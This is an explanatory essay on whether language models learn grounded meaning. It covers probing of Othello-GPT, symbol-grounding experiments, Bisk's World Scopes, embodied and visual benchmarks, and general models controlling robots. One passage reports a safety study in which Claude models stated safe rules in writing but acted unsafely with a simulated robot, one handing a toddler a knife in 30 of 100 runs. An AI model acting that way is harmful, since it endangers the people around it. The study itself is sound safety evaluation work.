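A language model can answer correctly by representing the situation or by relying on shallow patterns in the wording. To tell these apart, researchers examine the model's internal activity, the numbers each layer computes as it processes text. They train a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict some fact from those numbers. If the probe succeeds on new cases, the activity contains information about that fact.

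The model might still not use that information, so researchers also change the activity until the probe reads a different fact, then check whether the model's output changes to match.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, did both with a small model trained on the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board, and each move has to trap a line of the opponent's discs, which then change color. Li and colleagues trained the model to predict the next move in 20 million randomly generated games. Each game was a list of squares such as C4, and the training data didn't include the rules, the board or the color of any disc.

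After training, Othello-GPT's top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before. Memorization can't explain this. Li and colleagues chose one of the four possible opening moves and trained another copy without any games that started with it. That copy still predicted illegal moves only 0.02% of the time on games it had never seen.

They then trained probes to read whether each square was black, white or empty. The best probe misread 1.7% of squares, or about one per board, while probes of an untrained model misread about 26%. They then changed the model's activity *x* by repeatedly applying the rule *x′* ← *x* − *α* ∂*L*/∂*x*, where *L* measures how far the probe's reading is from the board they wanted and *α* sets the size of each step. In one case they turned a single white disc black.

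After the change, the model's predictions fit the altered position, as expected if it used this internal board. The predicted moves contained 0.12 errors on average, compared with 2.68 when Li and colleagues left the activity unchanged. The method also worked on positions that no legal game can reach, with 0.06 errors, so the model can't have been recalling similar positions from training.

Simpler probes, which can only take a weighted sum of the numbers, had misread at least 20% of squares in this experiment. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) explains why. The model represents discs as belonging to the player whose turn it is or to the opponent, and simple probes work once researchers train them on those categories. A probe may therefore fail only because researchers guessed wrong about how a model stores a fact.

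*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) calls the Othello work a "compelling affirmative example" of a model updating its internal picture as things change. The Othello work is also relevant to Bender and Koller's Java case, in which a model is trained on code but never shown what the code does. The Othello model was trained on moves and never shown their effects, but it could infer them because they determine which moves can come next. Ordinary text can teach unstated facts in the same way if those facts influence what people write. For example, people may never write that oranges squash more easily than baseballs, but they do write about juice at the bottom of a bag.

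Othello is an easy case, though. The transcripts include every move, the rules never change and each square has only three possible states. Li and colleagues also trained a model on a much smaller set of championship games. Its top prediction was legal about 95% of the time, but the best probe misread 9.4% of squares, or about six per board. Some of those errors may come from the probe rather than the model. Still, the result suggests that a model can predict well with an incomplete or partly wrong picture of the world, and will fail when a question depends on the missing parts.

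Research on ordinary language has found simpler structures. Li and colleagues report that Abdou and colleagues compared the internal activity of BERT, a text-only model, with a standard three-dimensional map of colors and found that the two had related geometry. Patel and Pavlick found that language models, given suitable prompts, could map words for colors and directions onto a grounded representation. These findings make it more plausible that Julian Michael's octopus could learn color words mostly from text.

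Jacob Andreas, one of Bisk's co-authors, has contributed similar evidence. With Belinda Li and Maxwell Nye, he trained two language models further on artificial language tasks and found that the models' activity at least weakly encoded the state of the world the text described. This finding is hard to reconcile with the 2020 paper's remark that such models search for co-occurrences "void of meaning".

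### People, events and causality

The 2020 paper also said that neural networks were unlikely ever to reliably posit that "people, events, and causality exist" unless they were "biased towards such solutions", meaning that something in their design or training favored that kind of explanation. The Othello model is a small counterexample to the general idea, because it came to represent a board even though Li and colleagues gave it no information about boards. People are harder to represent, since their beliefs and wishes are never directly visible in a text.

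Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026), in *On Emergent Social World Models*, asked whether language models have shared mechanisms for reasoning about minds. They gave 48 models two kinds of questions. One kind tested theory of mind, the ability to infer what people believe, want or feel, and the other tested whether models could work out what speakers imply. Models that did well on one kind tended to do well on the other, with a correlation of 0.68.

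Tsvilodub and colleagues then searched 20 of the models for units that respond differently to stories about mental states than to comparison stories. In one story about mental states, Tom leaves his keys in a bowl, Mia moves them to a drawer while he is out, and the model has to predict where Tom will look first. In a comparison story, a bus schedule is out of date, so the false information is in the schedule rather than in anyone's beliefs. The researchers switched off the units that best separated the two kinds of story, at most 1% of the total. Accuracy fell on questions about minds and on questions about implied meaning, and it fell further than when they switched off the same number of other units.

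The extra damage was small. For questions about minds, it was 0.06 on a statistical scale, compared with a total drop of 0.25. The researchers also couldn't show that implied meaning suffered more than grammar and simple inference. Switching off the units also hurt the models' ability to track objects, so the shared machinery may partly be a general skill at following who and what is where. Tsvilodub and colleagues call their evidence "suggestive", which seems right. It counts somewhat against the prediction about people, because nothing in the models' architecture requires them to treat beliefs as people do. But many of the models had further training after learning to predict text, and the experiment didn't test whether they can distinguish causes from correlations.

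### When the training data include a scene

Another of Bisk's 2020 co-authors, Joyce Chai, has studied how models come to connect words with what they refer to. For *The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models* (2026), Wu, Ma, Chai and colleagues trained small models from scratch on transcripts of conversations with children, which include notes about the scene, such as "takes book from mother". The researchers gave each word two unrelated codes, one for its use in a note and one for its use in speech, so the models started with no link between a book noted in the scene and the spoken word "book".

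They measured the connection by comparing two probabilities of the spoken word, one when the scene contains a book and one when it contains something else, such as a toy. The score is the average of

log [*P*(spoken "book" | book in scene) / *P*(spoken "book" | something else in scene)]

over many words and contexts. A positive score means that the matching scene makes the word easier to predict. The models' scores became positive during training, in a way that counts of which words occur together couldn't fully explain. The connection formed mainly in the middle layers, where certain components carry information from the scene forward to the point where the model predicts the word. Wu and colleagues found similar results when they replaced the notes with images, but not in an older type of network called an LSTM.

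The training data included the environment, so this experiment doesn't show that a model can ground words without one. Bender and Koller can accept the result, because their argument doesn't cover data that connect words to something else. The experiment does show that a model can learn the connection through ordinary next-word prediction when words and scenes appear together. This supports Bisk's proposal to give learners more than text.

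The Othello experiment doesn't refute the strict form of Bender and Koller's argument either, because a board position isn't a communicative intent and nothing connects the model's internal board to real discs. But the experiment does weaken the argument, because a model that has recovered so much structure from form may need very little else to connect its words to things.

Bisk and his co-authors have more to concede, because some text-only models contain usable representations of what the text is about, which counts against the stronger version of the 2020 claim. Their best remaining argument concerns knowledge that leaves no trace in what people write, such as how hard to grip an orange. Written tests are a poor way to check whether a model has that knowledge, and having a robot pack oranges would be a better one.

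## What changed once models could see and act, and what does Bisk say they lack?

Since 2020, developers have connected language models to cameras, web browsers and robot arms, so researchers can now test some of what Bisk and his co-authors could only predict. By their paper's criteria for the wider World Scopes, a learner is not in WS3 if it can succeed without perception, not in WS4 if someone could list all its possible actions and their consequences, and not in WS5 if it can reach its goals without a human partner. Today's systems don't fit these criteria neatly.

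### Which scopes have machines reached?

The first criterion is better for classifying tasks than models, because a multimodal model meets it on some tasks and not on others. The model needs perception to count the mugs in a photograph, but not to answer a history question accompanied by an irrelevant photograph. A model that only processes images is also outside WS4, because it takes no actions.

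Software agents are harder to place. Developers often train them by trial and error. The agent attempts a task, a program checks the result, and training makes the steps that led to success more likely. Such an agent learns from the consequences of its actions, which is much of what Bisk's group wanted from WS4. It is unclear whether anyone could list all those consequences, since even an agent with only a few keys to press could leave a live website in a great many possible states after a hundred keystrokes. Each scope also includes the one before it, so a coding agent that works entirely in text can't be in WS4, however much it has learned by acting, because it fails the perception test.

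On a loose reading of WS5, models tuned on human feedback come closest to it, because they could only learn which answers people prefer from people. But someone who ranks answers is judging the model, not cooperating with it. Bisk and colleagues also complained that the chatbots of 2020 often didn't learn from individual experiences, and they wanted "a persistent agent experiencing time", which a round of ratings before release doesn't produce.

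Robots are the strongest candidates for WS4. Google's RT-2, from 2023, was the first system called a vision-language-action model, meaning a multimodal model that produces robot movements. *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom* (Lee, 2026) explains how it works. Over 17 months, workers steered 13 robots by remote control through more than 130,000 tasks, and Google used the recordings to train a model that had already learned from text and images. Given an instruction and a camera image, RT-2 produces a string of numbers that set the gripper's position, its angle and how far it opens. The arm moves a few inches, the camera takes a new picture, and the cycle repeats.

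RT-2 needs its camera, so it meets the WS3 criterion. Like any robot arm in a real kitchen, it probably meets the WS4 criterion too. But it learned by copying people, while Bisk's group wanted a learner that tries things and sees what happens. It fails the WS5 criterion because a person gives the order but doesn't have to help carry it out.

### The frisbee forecast

In 2020, Bisk and colleagues used the question "Would a ceramic or paper plate make a better frisbee?" to distinguish learning by watching from learning by acting. They thought a learner with only video would probably answer incorrectly because it wouldn't understand how speed and shape create lift.

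They didn't give the answer, and it isn't obvious. A paper plate is light enough to flutter, while a ceramic one keeps its momentum but may shatter or injure whoever catches it. A model could work this out from written accounts of how things fly, or it could repeat someone else's answer, since the question has been online since 2020. So a good answer today would be only weak evidence against the forecast.

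Comparing what models say about a situation with what they do in it is more informative. In *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*, Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026) put five Claude models through six everyday scenarios, first as written hypotheticals and then while controlling a simulated robot. In writing, the models were nearly always helpful, honest and harmless. With the robot, they often failed to understand their surroundings and behaved much less safely. Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller model, brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. The researchers designed the scenarios to bring out failures, so the rates don't carry over to ordinary use. But Bisk's argument predicts this kind of gap, in which a model can state the right rule and still fail to recognize when it applies.

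### How well do models see?

Bisk has co-authored several benchmarks that measure parts of this gap. *OpenEQA* (2024) asks models questions about a physical space and also tests models that can't see the images. This control makes the WS3 criterion testable, because a question that models reliably answer without the images doesn't require perception.

In one part of the benchmark, an agent has to explore before it answers. OpenAI's GPT-4V scored 41.8 on a random sample of 184 of those questions, and *Beyond the Destination* (2025) reports 43.27 on the full set for a system built to explore more efficiently. Those scores are now dated, and *Embodied-BenchForge* (2026) has a newer set of six similar benchmarks, on which people averaged 85.89 and GPT-5.5 averaged 57.67. When models had to act as well as answer, GPT-5.5 completed 83% of tasks and people completed 98%. Several smaller models answered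 a fair share of the questions but completed almost no tasks, so a model can understand a scene without being able to act in it.

Thompson, Garcia-Lopez and Bisk (2025), in *REM*, tested whether models can keep track of objects as a camera moves. Each model saw between 2 and 64 pictures of a simple simulated scene with colored cones, spheres and blocks. The input also included a description of every camera movement between pictures, such as a 15-degree turn to the right. The model then had to answer questions such as how many blue objects there were or which of two objects appeared first.

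On a sample of 154 questions, people with unlimited time and a scratchpad averaged 97.8%, while OpenAI's o3 averaged 80.1% and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro 79.4%. o3 matched people at telling left from right, but on counting questions where the answer was two or more, it scored 59% and they scored 98%.

In the hardest test, the camera turned in a full circle. Halfway round, it faced a scene with the same layout as the first but different objects, except for one or two deliberate duplicates. If each view contained a red sphere, the correct count was two spheres. o3 counted too few objects 86% of the time when there was one duplicate and 90% when there were two. Thompson and colleagues conclude that models struggle to maintain a stable internal picture of a scene as the viewpoint changes. Some of the errors may be simple undercounting, because o3 also counted too few objects in single pictures.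 That explains less of the full-circle result, where o3 seems to have counted two matching objects as one.

These were models from 2025 or earlier. The more recent *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, grouped into families of four close variants. The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and all the variants. Visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped far less with it than with text.

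Kelly and colleagues started from questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong, and only 16 of the 544 concern commonsense and physical reasoning, so the 73% doesn't measure how often models misperceive things in general. Still, the result supports Bisk's view that perception is a separate source of knowledge, since models couldn't easily reason around what they had failed to see. *HumanSightBench* (2026), a set of 2,876 visual questions that are easy for people, also found consistent weaknesses in models.

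### Tools and other people

Bisk also helped build WebArena, which gives agents tasks on realistic websites. Such an agent knows the effects of its actions only through its tools' output, which can be wrong. *Tools Fail* (Sun, Min and colleagues, 2024), which Bisk co-wrote, studies "silent" errors, in which a tool returns a wrong result without warning. It tests whether models notice these errors, using a faulty calculator and a planning task for embodied agents, and reports promising early results for recovery methods.

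*Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026), a large evaluation of an OpenAI model on robot tasks, found that Astra still often struggles to tell whether an action has physically succeeded. An agent can catch a false report only if it has some independent idea of what should have happened, just as someone who has carried many bags of oranges knows when one feels too light.

For the social scope, Bisk co-authored SOTOPIA, in which agents pursue social goals in conversation. In a follow-up, *SOTOPIA-π*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2024) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on conversations that another language model had rated highly. It became as good as a GPT-4 agent at reaching social goals, but ratings by a language model overestimated agents trained this way. The agent learned from social interaction without a human partner, so it fails the WS5 criterion, and the inflated ratings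 are a good argument for that criterion.

### General models at the controls

Until recently, engineers used language models to plan a robot's steps and left the movements to a specialized program called a policy. In *An Unexpected Robot Policy*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-6 Astra choose the movements too, without first training it to control robots. Simple software converted the positions it chose into joint motions. On 42 simulated tasks with 50 attempts each, Astra succeeded 22.5% of the time. The best of the 40 specialized policies on the benchmark's public leaderboard succeeded 19.3% of the time.

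Results differed sharply by type of task, which the average doesn't show. On open-ended tasks, Astra succeeded 31% of the time, while the specialized policy with the best overall score succeeded only 2% of the time. On precision tasks, Astra succeeded 4% of the time and one specialized policy 20%. In a game that involves matching an opponent's tile, Astra could pick out the right tile but never completed the task, which another policy completed 90% of the time. While building a tower, Astra knocked over the blocks already in place as it reached for the next one.

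Zhang and colleagues describe these failures as limits in physical commonsense, meaning an implicit grasp of contact, force and collisions. This is close to the knowledge Bisk's group thought text would leave out. But Zhang's group cautions that it can't tell whether the failures come from missing knowledge or from poor perception or an awkward interface. Astra, for instance, received no depth measurements.

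*Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* reports 81.9% for Astra on the same benchmark when it could study recorded demonstrations beforehand and take up to ten times the usual number of steps. The extra steps alone roughly tripled its success, because it could notice a failed attempt and try again. Safety, wear and time limit how often a real robot can do that. Astra was good at picking things up from a table but had trouble with soft objects and precise contact, and it couldn't reliably recover from irreversible mistakes such as crushing an orange.

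*VICTR* (2026) reached a similar conclusion in a small trial. Astra was already a capable planner, but it was held back by physical execution, where specialized policies still had the advantage. That advantage is shrinking fast. Playground, a company that evaluates robot-control systems, publishes an index of them in *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026). General language models ranked first and second in November, ahead of every system built specifically for robot control. Precision tasks had seen no measurable progress in the year to August, but the leading system's odds of success on them rose 21-fold in three months. Robots are still slow, though, and most tasks on real robots remain unsolved.

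### Was the knowledge already there?

One reading of this history is that Bisk was right that models needed perception and action, since they improved when they got them. Another is that, before developers added cameras and motors, the models had already learned most of what they needed from text, which the 2020 paper did not predict.

An experiment at Princeton supports the second reading. Scientific American's *Scientists Are Putting ChatGPT Brains Inside Robot Bodies* reports that researchers asked GPT-3, a text-only model, to describe the purpose of 27 tools, and used its answers in training a simulated robot arm. An arm with ordinary training reached for the curved end of an unfamiliar crowbar, while the arm trained with GPT-3's descriptions picked it up by the long end. The descriptions had provided useful knowledge about how to hold an object, which was supposed to come from handling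 it.

RT-2 is a less clear case. When researchers told a robot running it to move a Coke can to a picture of Taylor Swift, the robot did so, although she appeared nowhere in its robot data. Lee reports that Karol Hausman, who worked on the system, told an interviewer the knowledge came "all from Internet data". But that data included images, and text alone could not have taught RT-2 to recognize her face. By Bisk's definitions, RT-2 drew on WS3 as well as WS2.

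Reading about a task can also work better than practicing it. Bisk himself co-wrote a 2023 paper, *SPRING: GPT-4 Out-performs RL Algorithms by Studying Papers and Reasoning*, in which a model that had read about a task did better than programs that learned it by trial and error, a method called reinforcement learning (RL).

Astra's success seems to favor the second reading too, but GPT-5.5's performance makes that less certain. Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-5.5, with the same controls, succeeded less than 1% of the time. It had also learned from an enormous amount of text, so more written knowledge is unlikely to explain a 25-fold difference. Better perception or spatial reasoning might explain it, and so might robot data in Astra's original training. The researchers didn't train Astra further, but OpenAI may already have included such data.

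Astra's use of demonstrations bears on the most ambitious premise of 2020, that some physical knowledge is "possibly incommunicable by language". Before each test, Astra studied recordings and wrote itself a package of notes, code and reference movements. A fresh session then read the package, with no change to the model's parameters. On four tasks for a simulated humanoid, this preparation raised success from 70.8% to 90.8%. Much know-how can evidently pass between sessions this way, but much of the package consisted of recorded movements and pictures, so not all of the know-how was in language. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes a stricter design, in which a model practices each task five times and may keep only its own notes and code for the scored attempts.

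The second reading explains the models' planning better, because text and images from the Internet gave them far more usable knowledge of kitchens, tools and goals than Bisk's group expected. The first reading still better explains their problems with grip, force and timing, where they fail even when they seem to know what to do. But several of those weaknesses shrank within months, so it is risky to assume they are permanent.

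### What Bisk has said since 2020

Bisk's public remarks since *Experience Grounds Language* are few and mostly short. The clearest, which is also the oldest, comes from an essay that Hunter published in November 2021. He wrote, as bluntly as the joint paper's slogans, that learning a language requires "physically existing in the world" and not being just "a brain in a jar", and that a child "doesn't learn language from reading Wikipedia".

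His research plan in the essay was less strict than that opening suggests, since he expected web data to help. He asked how vision and language systems trained on the web could build compatible representations of the world, then how to build agents that follow instructions in simulations, and finally how to move those agents into reality. He also warned that every simulator limits what an agent can learn. A simulator that lets an agent roll objects around reveals something about their size and mass but may not show how they squash.

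He wrote in the same essay that a household robot with the flexibility to learn new chores "won't be anytime soon". Rogers reports in *Google DeepMind wants Gemini to power many different robots* that in July 2026 Google DeepMind showed robots fetching snacks, changing light bulbs and tying knots, but that such machines still struggle with everyday chores. The forecast was too vague for this demonstration to disprove it.

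Bisk also appeared with two roboticists on the podcast "Does Compute", which Carnegie Mellon sponsors. GeekWire's episode page, *Language & Robots, with Henny Admoni, Zeynep Temel and Yonatan Bisk*, is undated. Its description mentions how robots can help people connect abstract thought to real situations, but doesn't attribute any particular view to him.

Bisk's most quotable remark is probably a joke. CMU Robotics Institute's *Language* announces a talk by him on Friday, March 15, a date that fits 2024. The abstract argues that because language is now the basis of foundation models (large models that developers adapt to many uses), it must be "the most important modality for all of AGI" (artificial general intelligence) and will take over the whole job of controlling robots. Bisk had spent years arguing that language depends on perception and action, and the talk's title asks why robots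 can't use language, so the remark reads as irony about the enthusiasm of the time. Quoted without that context, it would suggest that he had changed his mind.

His homepage suggests that he isn't one. In a copy that lists visitor arrangements for 2026, Bisk calls language "the abstract social codification of our world and experiences", which implies that experience comes before words. The most specific recent statement of what models lack is in the *REM* paper, which he wrote with two co-authors. Thompson and colleagues write that the inability to form integrated world models is "a primary bottleneck" for using multimodal models in embodied AI. None of these statements addresses the robot results of late 2026.

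Jesse Thomason, co-first author of the 2020 paper, has spoken to the press in more detail, but his views aren't necessarily Bisk's. Thomason told Scientific American that a language model has "digested recipe after recipe after recipe", so a robot's programmers no longer have to spell out what cooking involves. He said he wants to use such models for what they are good at, "sounding like someone who knows what he's talking about". In some of his work, a language model proposes a plan, and a conventional program written by an expert decides what the robot may do.
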